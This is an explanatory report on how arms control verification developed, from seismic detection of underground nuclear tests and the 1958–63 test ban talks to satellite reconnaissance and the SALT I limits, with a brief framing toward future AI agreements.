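# How verification of nuclear, chemical and biological arms control changed from 1958 to 2026, and what it suggests for AI

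## What verification does and how its capability is measured

Arms control verification means determining whether the parties to an arms agreement are keeping to it. Its modern history begins with the Geneva talks of 1958, where the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom tried to agree to end nuclear testing. It has since spread from test sites to missile bases, reactors, chemical plants and laboratories. A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have done the same. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes each side's usual starting assumption that the other would cheat if it felt sure enough of getting away with it.

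*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses this record as a case study for agreements on AI. Those agreements would also have to cover equipment with both civilian and military uses, much of it held by companies that guard their secrets.

### Monitoring and judging

Monitoring is collecting information about what a state is doing. Verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping its agreement. Not all sources keep the two terms separate. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, places the judgement "at the political level" but says he will use the two words interchangeably. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, combines both in one definition.

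The distinction matters because the two activities fail in different ways. A seismometer can miss an explosion, which is a failure of monitoring. Two governments can also look at the same clear photograph of a building and disagree about whether the treaty forbids it, which a better camera would not resolve.

Verification is meant to catch violators, give compliant states a way to show their compliance, and deter cheating through the risk of exposure. UNIDIR points out that a system can deter without being perfect, since a violator never knows how long it will go undetected.

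### From a tremor to an accusation

An underground nuclear test sends seismic waves through the Earth. Any observable trace of an activity, such as these waves, is called a signature. Getting from a signature to an accusation takes four steps.

Detecting the test means recognising in a seismometer's record that something other than wind, surf or traffic has shaken the ground. Locating it means working out the source's position and depth from the signals at several stations. Identifying it, also called discrimination, means deciding whether the source was a nuclear explosion, an earthquake, a collapse in a mine or a quarry blast. Attributing it means naming the state responsible, which is trivial for a blast under a country's own test site but can be hard for an explosion over the open ocean, or for a gas that has crossed several borders before anyone samples it.

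In seismology, detecting an event has tended to be easier than identifying its cause. In July 1985 an array of instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kilotons (kt, thousands of tons of TNT equivalent) from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times the background noise. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that analysts could class over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes from their location alone, because they were too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test. The rest needed finer methods. Quarry blasts were the hardest to tell apart from nuclear tests, because a chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way as a nuclear one.

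Other activities leave different signatures. A missile silo has a shape that a satellite can photograph, plutonium and uranium emit radiation, and a warhead store needs unusual guards and fences. Some activities leave very little to detect. Ifft warns that a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium might be difficult to detect, and that a laser plant would be even harder.

### Thresholds and error ranges

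A system's detection threshold is the smallest event that it finds with a stated probability. Analysts can always lower the threshold by taking fainter signals seriously, but this produces more false alarms, which are harmless events that look like violations.

A seismic network's threshold also depends on whether it must detect an explosion or identify it, and on whether the state tries to hide the test. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a hypothetical set of stations entirely outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions below 1 kt anywhere in the country if the surrounding rock carried the energy well. The stations could identify explosions at about 1 kt if nobody tried to hide them. If the state did try, the office claimed high confidence only above 10 kt. Most experts thought that stations on Soviet soil, together with strict treaty rules on testing and on large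 industrial blasts, would lower that threshold to around 5 kt. A single number for what seismology "can detect" therefore describes only one of these situations, and the one people choose often matches their view of the treaty.

Confidence levels can be chosen just as selectively, because a rough method and a precise one can give nearly the same range at different confidence levels. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kt, and Americans argued for years over whether seismologists could measure Soviet explosions well enough to police it. By convention, a "factor of 2" uncertainty means a 95 per cent chance that the true yield lies between half and twice the measured one, so a reading of 150 kt gives a range of 75 to 300 kt. At 50 per cent confidence, the same method gives a range of 118 to 191 kt. A much better method, with a factor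 of 1.3, gives nearly that range (115 to 195 kt) at 95 per cent confidence.

A wide error range does not give a state an equally wide margin for cheating. If the errors are random, a state that fires a 200 kt device cannot know whether the reading will come out low or high. It can exploit only a systematic error that it knows about, such as a wrong allowance for local geology that makes every reading too low. Random errors are also a problem for honest states, because if one fired every test at exactly the 150 kt limit, about half the readings would come out above it.

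### What seven inspections can find

The value of an inspection depends largely on discrimination, as an invented but realistic example shows. Suppose a network records 100 ambiguous events in a country in one year, one of them is a hidden nuclear test, and the treaty allows seven inspections a year, the number the United States was seeking in early 1963. If inspectors pick sites at random, they have a 7 per cent chance of visiting the right one. Doubling the quota would take great diplomatic effort and raise that chance to 14 per cent.

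If seismologists improve their methods until they can identify 95 of the events as earthquakes, only five ambiguous events remain. The same quota of seven inspections then covers all of them, and the chance of visiting the test site rises to 100 per cent.

That figure depends on the hidden test being among the five. If the improved method misclassifies one real test in ten as an earthquake, the chance falls to 90 per cent. Inspectors who reach the right place must also find proof of an explosion deep underground. But a state developing a weapon may need more than one test. If it hides five among the 100 events, even random inspection has about a 31 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, and a cautious government might well find that risk too high.

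### Declared sites, undeclared sites and the means of looking

Most treaties start from declarations, in which each state reports what it has and where. Inspectors then compare the report with what they find. Verification works best for counting what is at declared sites. Ifft credits the United States and Russia with high confidence in their counts of each other's deployed missiles and bombers.

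Undeclared sites, which a state had a duty to report but did not, are harder to check than declared ones because inspectors have no list to compare them with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, built its original system around declared facilities, and Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Ifft gives three cases in which hidden weapons-related work came to light, in Iraq after a war, in Iran after a tip from a dissident group, and in the Soviet Union after a fatal leak.

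Dual-use facilities, which have both permitted and prohibited uses, make compliance harder to judge even when the state has declared them. A total ban is usually easier to check than a limit, because if no missiles are allowed, a single missile is a violation. Finding dual-use equipment doesn't prove a violation, because the equipment is legal and only some of its uses are prohibited. According to UNIDIR, negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted that nobody could track every chemical with a possible military use, so they sorted the worrying ones into three schedules and applied a different level of checking to each.

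States have two broad ways to check compliance. One is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, used without the other side's help. The phrase is deliberately vague, and UNIDIR calls it a euphemism for every source a state has, including its intelligence services. Treaties from 1972 onward protect these means by forbidding states to interfere with them or deliberately hide from them. But states reserve the right to frustrate spying on matters outside the treaty, and the peace research institute SIPRI describes the boundary between verification and spying as very sensitive, especially between rivals who distrust each other.

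On-site inspection sends foreign or international inspectors to a site. Routine inspections follow a schedule, short-notice inspections give the host less time to clean up the site, and continuous monitoring keeps people or instruments at a factory gate for years. A state can also demand a challenge inspection at a site it suspects, whether or not the site has been declared. Unlike satellites, inspectors can see inside buildings. But The Foreign Service Journal (2009) stresses that an inspection covers only one place at one time, and that the inspected country is sovereign and must agree to every element of it. Hosts bargain hard over those elements, for reasons that range from hiding violations to protecting commercial secrets. Many treaties therefore allow "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty or switch off a computer.

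### Discovery in time

Detecting a violation is of limited use if the violator already has what it wanted. UNIDIR therefore says that verification should detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond, and ideally detect preparations before the violation itself. Detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its detection, matters as much as the chance of detection.

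Even if outsiders have only a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret weapons programme, they have about a 65 per cent chance of discovering it within ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). But discovery takes ten years on average, and if the programme needs only three years to produce a weapon, the chance of discovering it in time is about 27 per cent.

The calculation treats each year as an independent chance of detection. This probably overstates the system's ability to detect secret programmes, because some are better hidden than others. If half of them leak enough to give outsiders a 20 per cent chance of detection each year, and the other half never leak and so are never detected, the average chance in the first year is still 10 per cent, but the chance over ten years drops to about 45 per cent.

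### How much is enough

Thresholds, error ranges and yearly odds all describe capability, and specialists can debate them using data. Whether a capability is adequate depends on how much risk a government will accept in return for the treaty's benefits. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to a frozen river that two parties have promised not to cross. Engineers can measure the ice, but how thin it must be to deter a crossing depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank.

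American administrations have given this political test different names. In the 1970s verification had to be "adequate". The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective", and *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, presents the change as a move to a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection. But the definitions are hard to tell apart. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the American negotiator Paul Nitze took "effective" to mean that the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* defines "adequacy" in almost the same terms, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes past American practice in much the same way. The standard probably changed less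 than the amount of access Washington wanted before it would call the standard met.

Whether a violation is "militarily significant" depends on the arsenal it adds to. Ten extra missiles in an arsenal of a thousand change little, but ten warheads in a country that has promised to have none change a lot. Better instruments cannot remove the need for judgement, because people who agree on what the instruments can detect may still disagree about the treaty. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science*, concluded that even extensive networks inside a country could not guarantee identifying every underground explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that some tests would always be too small to catch, but held that a total ban could still count as adequately verifiable if its advantages outweighed whatever a cheat might gain from such tests.

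### The main treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2022) divides the nuclear record into an era of national technical means and a later era of on-site inspections. The dates below mostly support this division. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had no verification provisions, and the United States used its own sensors to monitor compliance. The US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, list these sensors by type. Before 1987, only the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought routine inspection.

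| Treaty | Date | How states checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | National sensors: seismic, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in air, radioactive particles and gases, satellites |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Declarations of nuclear material and IAEA inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | No inspectorate; states send information to the United Nations |
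| SALT I Interim Agreement and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | National technical means, with a ban on interference and deliberate concealment |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (150 kt limit) | 1974, in force 1990 | Distant seismic stations; joint measurements at the test sites from 1988 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987, ended 2019 | Data exchanges, monitoring at factory gates and about 850 on-site inspections, the last in 2001 |
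| START I (long-range nuclear forces) | 1991, in force 1994–2009 | Satellites, data exchanges and more than 1,100 inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Declarations, routine inspections and a right to challenge inspection |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996, not in force | A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations; on-site inspection only after entry into force |
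| New START (long-range nuclear forces) | In force 2011, expiry 2026 | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

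## Why underground tests escaped the 1963 test ban

Opponents of nuclear testing first objected to it because of fallout. In 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. In 1956 American weapons laboratories sometimes had to wait up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable, and they began to consider testing underground. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired RAINIER, a 1.7 kt device, beneath the Nevada desert, and all its radioactivity stayed in the ground. Distant observers could detect such a test only by its seismic waves.

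RAINIER was still the only underground nuclear test of its kind when governments began asking whether they could police a test ban. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the early talks, shows how little anyone could learn from one test. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, first announced that instruments had detected RAINIER no further than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording made in Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had recorded many other signals of similar size in the same 24 hours, so an analyst who did not know when to look would have had no reason to pick out RAINIER.

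Estimates of how many monitoring stations a test ban would need were rough. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that witnesses before a Senate subcommittee in early 1958 thought between 10 and 25 stations in the Soviet Union would be enough. A government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe settled on 24, with mobile inspection teams, and claimed that this system could detect explosions of one or two kilotons.

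### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from East and West met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to work out how to detect violations of a test ban, but their governments disagreed about the meeting's purpose. President Eisenhower had described technical studies as "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible.

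The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, which produce sound, radio signals and radioactive debris. For underground tests, they had one accepted way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first seismic wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. One clear downward first motion therefore identifies an earthquake, but upward motions alone don't prove an explosion, because the stations may all lie where the earthquake pushed outward.

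The method needed many stations, well spread around the event, and the experts required a strong signal at five or more. It also needed stations that the suspected country did not control because, as Western delegates pointed out, switching a few wires would make an upward movement look like a downward one.

| Proposal | Stations on land | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Hear atmospheric tests; existing earthquake stations would cover underground ones |
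| American study | About 650 | Identify 90 per cent of underground events equivalent to 1 kt or more |
| British, adopted with small changes | 160 to 170, plus about ten ships | Identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more, and a few at 1 kt |

Raising the target from 1 kt to 5 kt accounted for most of the difference between 650 stations and 170. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville notes that the Soviet network could never have met the first-motion rule at 1 kt, because five of its stations would not have received clear signals. He also noticed that the Soviets had pressed for the 1 kt target. He concluded that they did not intend to test in secret, because a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive system. The Soviets had also agreed to accept 15 to 20 foreign-designed control posts on their territory, each with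 a staff of 30 or more.

The adopted network would still leave some events of 5 kilotons or more unidentified each year, about 20 by the Soviet estimate and about 100 by the American one. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, since a government could always claim that a deep explosion had been an earthquake. The experts accepted inspection in principle but did not settle who would order it. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger a visit, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

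### The estimate darkens

Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked. Just before the talks, the United States had carried out HARDTACK II, a test series that included several underground shots. Richards and Zavales count eight, two of which yielded useful seismic data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, counts seven and says five produced significant seismic waves.

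In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the new data were discouraging. The agreed network would reach its 90 per cent success rate for explosions of about 20 kt, rather than 5 kt. Seismologists now believed they had overestimated the magnitude (a logarithmic measure of how strongly an event shakes the ground) of the RAINIER test, because the seven best stations had given unusually high readings. Small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, so an explosion that shakes the ground less than expected must be distinguished from many more earthquakes. First motion had also proved harder to make out against the background noise.

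Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave Congress the estimate that most hurt the case for banning underground tests. He estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Inspecting that many sites seemed impossible. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew the number for those two countries was about zero.

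Romney's estimate drew on three inputs, and all three turned out to be wrong in the direction that made monitoring look harder:

- He put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year worldwide. The later figure is about 7,500.
- He thought the Geneva network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5. Later experience gave 3 to 3.5 for a sparser network, which means signals about ten times weaker.
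- He took magnitude 4.75 to correspond to an explosion of about 19 kt. It turned out to mean about 10 kt in the wet volcanic rock of Nevada, and only 2.5 kt at what became the main Soviet test site.

If only the earthquake count had been corrected, his figure for the Soviet Union and China would have fallen proportionally, to roughly 40 to 190 a year. The other two corrections reduced it further, but reaching zero also required a better way of identifying earthquakes than first motion.

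Romney could hardly have known how well Soviet rock carried seismic waves, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive in Kirgizia (now Kyrgyzstan) and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt explosion under RAINIER conditions. The claim now looks right, but Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force, refused to accept it because the Soviets had given no confirming details.

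Scientists from both sides had already argued over the HARDTACK data in late 1959 at Technical Working Group 2, a meeting in Geneva. The Soviets wanted to leave out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions. They had a physical reason, because the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves at about that distance, but the omission also raised the average magnitude. John Tukey, an American mathematician, replied that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way".

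The Americans' final estimate of the seismic magnitude of a 1 kt explosion was 3.65, and the Soviets' was 4.2. Barth shows that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be at least as large as a 1 kt test if the American estimate was right, but only 3,000 if the Soviet one was. Later calibrations give about 3.9 for Nevada, roughly halfway between the two estimates, and about 4.45 for the main Soviet site, above even the Soviet estimate.

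### The big hole

Latter had meanwhile found a more basic objection to a ban. An underground explosion normally crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock, sending out strong seismic waves. If the device explodes inside a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300 kt explosion could look like a 1 kt one.

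The White House asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner to examine the problem. In March 1959 the panel concluded that a cavity could probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. With a detection threshold of 5 kt, a state could hide a 50 kt test if the factor was ten, or a 1,500 kt test if it was 300, the other estimate. The panel was also more hopeful about detection. It proposed 100 seismometers at each station instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which it thought could identify 98 per cent of 1 kt events. It also asked for a large research budget, and the money that followed funded Project VELA, the Pentagon's programme of detection research.

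Soviet negotiators were outraged, and asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money working out how to evade it. In the working group, their scientists first argued that setting off the explosion in a cavity would make no difference to the signal or might even strengthen it. Richards and Zavales say the scientists eventually conceded the theory but denied that anyone could make it work in practice. Barth says they rejected it as speculation to the end. Small British trials with TNT supported the principle, as did later American trials, although the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of less than 300.

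### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed that the ban cover underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It wanted to inspect around 30 per cent of unidentified seismic events, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviets accepted the threshold but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. They offered no inspection quota at that point, and later proposed three inspections a year.

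The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a huge test series that it had clearly been preparing. It carried out its first underground test on 11 October. Six stations in a new American-built worldwide network and one in Sweden recorded the explosion, but few people in the West knew of it, and the press reported a test in February 1962 as the first Soviet underground test.

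American research meanwhile gave mixed results. In December 1961 the United States fired GNOME, a 3 kt device, in New Mexico salt. It produced stronger signals than a 5 kt shot in Nevada, which helped the case for monitoring. But the standard calculations put its depth at about 130 kilometres instead of the actual 350 metres or so, and analysts would have classed an event that deep as an earthquake.

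Better earthquake records helped more. The old estimate of 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 came from records from 1932 and 1936, and newer data lowered it to about 40. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events of that size a year. They dropped the magnitude threshold from their draft treaty, making the proposed ban comprehensive, and began to ask for fewer inspections.

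In November 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the American negotiator Arthur Dean told his Soviet counterpart that Washington might accept eight to ten on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev came to believe the number was two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, and that he had hoped the Soviet side would make a matching move. Jacobson and Stein trace part of the confusion to a private talk in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, urged a Soviet scientist to get Moscow to accept a small number so that bargaining could begin. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three because he believed that would settle the matter.

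The United States came down to seven inspections, and the Soviets stayed at three. (The two sides were also stuck at seven and three over automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, so the two disputes are easy to confuse.) If one of the 10 to 15 unidentified events in the American estimate had been a hidden test, seven random inspections would have had a 47 to 70 per cent chance of reaching it, and three would have had a 20 to 30 per cent chance. That difference applies only to large events. The revised count of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 was 170 a year, and neither quota would have covered a large share of those that seismologists could not identify.

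On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Kennedy's envoy went to Moscow and tried again for a full ban. The only seismologist in his delegation asked to meet Soviet colleagues and was told that they were all out of town or unavailable. The negotiators gave up on a full ban within days and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July.

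### Science or politics

The technical doubts were genuine. Bethe wanted a test ban, yet he defended the decoupling theory alongside Latter in Geneva. GNOME showed that analysts could get an explosion's location badly wrong even in the United States. The first-motion test failed in practice, and nobody had a proven replacement. Barth found nothing in the American scientists' instructions telling them to disagree with the Soviets, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

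Even so, Barth found that every scientist's position in the working group matched his nationality, although the Americans differed among themselves about whether they wanted a ban. The numbers of inspections proposed, three and seven, had even less to do with seismology. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls them political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. Khrushchev told Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering it only to get an agreement, and his government had long treated inspectors as potential spies. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that he could have found them for a comprehensive ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continue, which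 suggests that better seismometers would not have persuaded them to support a full ban.

The technical errors probably mattered most in 1959 and 1960, when testing had stopped and the Soviets were willing to accept a magnitude threshold. Romney's estimate of hundreds of suspicious earthquakes made any acceptable number of inspections look useless. By 1963 the estimates had improved greatly and the two sides were only four inspections apart. They still could not agree, and politics explains that failure better than the technical errors do.

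The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and carried out more than 1,500 over the next three decades, about one a week. Monitoring those tests taught seismologists much of what they had not known in Geneva. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a comprehensive ban to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although the worldwide network still needed more stations in and around Eurasia. Nobody built the 170-station Geneva system, which Richards and Zavales estimate would have worked down to magnitude 3, about ten times better than the 1963 US standard.

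## Satellites and missile limits, 1960–1998

Long-range missiles were easier to monitor from a distance than small underground tests. A missile silo takes many months to build, stays in one place for decades and is easy to recognize from above. But in the 1950s the United States had no safe way to look. The Soviet Union had rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal to let each side fly over the other's territory, and on 1 May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Eisenhower then stopped the flights. McDonald (1995) estimates in *CORONA* that they had covered about a tenth of the area analysts wanted to search.

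### Film from orbit

The replacement was CORONA, a series of camera satellites that the CIA and the US Air Force operated from 1960 to 1972 under cover of a scientific programme. The satellites sent their film back to Earth. A competing design developed its film on board and sent a scan to the ground by radio, but according to The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance*, it could deliver only a few hundred pictures in the time CORONA took thousands.

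*A Tribute to the People of the Air Force Satellite Control Facility* (Steury, 2007) describes how a satellite returned its film. The satellite tilted to point 60 degrees downward and released a capsule containing the exposed film. Small rockets spun the capsule to steady it, a larger one slowed it enough to leave orbit, and another set reduced the spin. The capsule then shed its heat shield and opened its parachutes, and a cargo plane trailing a hook caught it over the Pacific. A failure at any step could lose every picture. Crews missed or lost 25 of the first 74 practice drops, and the first eight camera missions produced no images.

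The ninth CORONA satellite mission, on 18 August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory in a day than all the U-2 flights together. American estimates in 1959 and 1960 had put the number of operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as high as 300. Steury reports that CORONA reduced the figure to 25, and within another year to four.

Those first pictures were coarse. Ground resolution is the smallest gap at which an analyst can tell two objects apart, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. McDonald gives CORONA's early resolution as 8 to 12 metres. (Steury gives about 30 metres for the first mission, but elsewhere gives 12 for the same camera.) By 1972, better lenses, better film and steadier satellites had improved the resolution to about 1.8 metres.

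### Sharper, wider, more often, sooner

Three more American systems followed. The table gives approximate figures, and KENNEN's resolution is The Space Review's estimate of its design goal.

| Satellite | In use | Ground resolution | Area photographed | Delay before analysts saw the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | 1960–1972 | 12 m, later under 2 m | 4 million km² on the first successful mission, 29 million on late ones | Days to weeks |
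| GAMBIT | 1963–1984 | 0.75 m, later 0.3 m | Chosen sites, often over 1,000 per mission | Days to weeks |
| HEXAGON | 1971–1984 | 0.3 to 0.9 m | 69 million km² planned per mission | Days to weeks |
| KENNEN | From 1976 | 0.3 to 0.45 m | Not public | Minutes |

At a resolution of 12 metres, analysts could find an airfield or a large missile complex, and at 2 metres they could pick out individual launch sites and submarines. GAMBIT's sharper images let them measure weapons and judge which type of missile a site held. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012) attributes this sharpness to a much longer lens and a very low orbit. But GAMBIT photographed only small areas, so its operators had to know where to point it.

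HEXAGON satellites searched large areas. One frame covered a strip about 555 kilometres wide and 31 kilometres long, and a single mission was planned to cover three times the area of the Soviet Union. Wide coverage let analysts conclude that something was absent, which is necessary for verifying a treaty limit. In 1968 an American intelligence report stated without qualification that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. A few sharp photographs of known bases could not have supported that claim. Even CORONA's coverage had gaps, because on most missions cloud hid about half of what it photographed.

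Revisit time, the interval between two looks at the same place, determined whether analysts could follow a change. In June 1961 CORONA photographed a Soviet site at Yurya where some clearings only suggested future construction. Pictures taken a year later showed launch pads being built. HEXAGON's orbit brought it over each place with the sun at the same angle, so shadows stayed comparable and new objects stood out. But frequent looks were expensive. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes a plan to search built-up areas twice every six months for mobile missile defences. In the worst case, this would have raised HEXAGON launches from four a year to six and cost an extra $96 million.

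The delay in returning film mattered most when events moved fast. In August 1968 a CORONA satellite photographed Soviet forces preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film came down after the invasion. The KENNEN satellite, launched on 19 December 1976, used light-sensitive electronics instead of film and sent its pictures through a relay satellite to a ground station in the United States. To pay for KENNEN, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency in charge of American spy satellites, stopped work on a camera meant to resolve objects of 2.5 to 13 centimetres.

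That sharper camera would probably have added little to arms control. As The Space Review's *Exquisitely unnecessary* recounts, the Pentagon official Ivan Selin argued in early 1969 that counting Soviet weapons did not require it, and that covers would hide a missile's warheads from any camera overhead. The physicist David Fried had also calculated that atmospheric turbulence limits a satellite's resolution to 5 to 10 centimetres, however good its optics. Getting images sooner also added little to counting silos, because a half-built silo would still be there when the film arrived.

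### Limits that a camera could check

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites. The Interim Agreement froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers and capped the launch tubes on submarines.

Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. The United States put the Soviet total at 1,618 ICBM launchers, against 1,054 of its own, but the agreement gave no figure for either side. Satellites could also count submarine missile tubes, because submarines spent months in known shipyards and the tubes had hatches on deck. The two sides also agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent. For a silo 5 metres across, 15 per cent is 75 centimetres, which was far too small for CORONA satellites to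 detect but large enough for GAMBIT satellites.

The match between the treaty's limits and what satellites could photograph was deliberate. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* says that intensive research went into verifying agreements without access to the other side's territory. The satellite program also depended on arms control. When the Nixon administration cancelled the HEXAGON satellite in 1969 to save money, CIA papers pointed out that the American proposals assumed its photographs would be available, and the White House reversed the decision.

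NRO staff were less confident than the negotiators who relied on them. One officer wanted to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do, and another complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO on the subject. McDonald and Widlake report that even Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, apparently worried about "Potemkin Village" deceptions, or sites arranged to mislead a camera.

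In both agreements, each side agreed to rely on its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use deliberate concealment to impede them. Neither text mentioned satellites, whose existence both governments still treated as secret. In 1969, NASA had proposed an openly acknowledged verification satellite, partly so that the United States could challenge a violation without exposing secret sources, but the administration did not take up the idea.

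The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. Analysts had to decide whether a new cover was ordinary practice or an attempt to hide something. It was also unclear whether developing a weapon to destroy satellites would break the ban on interference.

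The two governments took such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum whose role is described in the text printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*. In 1973 American analysts noticed new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile bases. If the silos were for ICBMs, they broke the freeze. Soviet officials said they were protected launch-control posts, and the United States accepted this in 1977, after further talks and more intelligence. The United States also complained in 1974 that Soviet concealment was increasing, but concluded in 1975 that the concealment had stopped expanding. The Soviets objected to shelters that American crews had put over silos during upgrades.

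These exchanges can be read as proof that the system worked, since satellites found the anomalies and diplomats dealt with them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* is more critical, and reports allegations that the Soviet Union had exploited the agreement to its legal limit, if not violated it. The silo dispute doesn't fully support either view, because satellites found the silos but their purpose remained in dispute for four years. The process was also informal. According to a declassified National Reconnaissance Office paper, there were no stated requirements for SALT verification, and issues usually came up when a photo-interpreter happened to notice unusual activity.

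### Warheads and spare missiles

A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. This became a serious problem as the United States and the Soviet Union developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. Replacing a single-warhead missile with one that carried ten would add nine warheads without adding a launcher.

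American officials considered a ban on testing MIRVs because radar and other sensors could detect the tests. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO explained why the ban would be hard to define. A MIRV test releases several objects in space, and so did American spy satellites when they sent back their film. Allen examined the time and place of release, the weight, the propulsion and the way each object slowed in the atmosphere, and found that none of these reliably distinguished a film capsule from a warhead. American planners had also listed a limit on throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, without saying how anyone could verify it.

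SALT I did not limit MIRVs, and both sides went on to deploy them in large numbers. According to a declassified paper held by the National Reconnaissance Office, limits on quality are generally harder to verify than limits on quantity. The paper concludes that the features SALT I barred the two sides from concealing made up a declining share of those that affected the strategic balance. The agreement could be verified partly because it left out features that were becoming more important.

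SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, used a counting rule to deal with the problem. If a type of missile had been flight-tested with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever its missile actually carried. Monitors then needed to observe the tests, by radar and by intercepting the missile's radio data, instead of looking inside each silo. The rule gave a usable upper limit on the number of warheads but not a true count.

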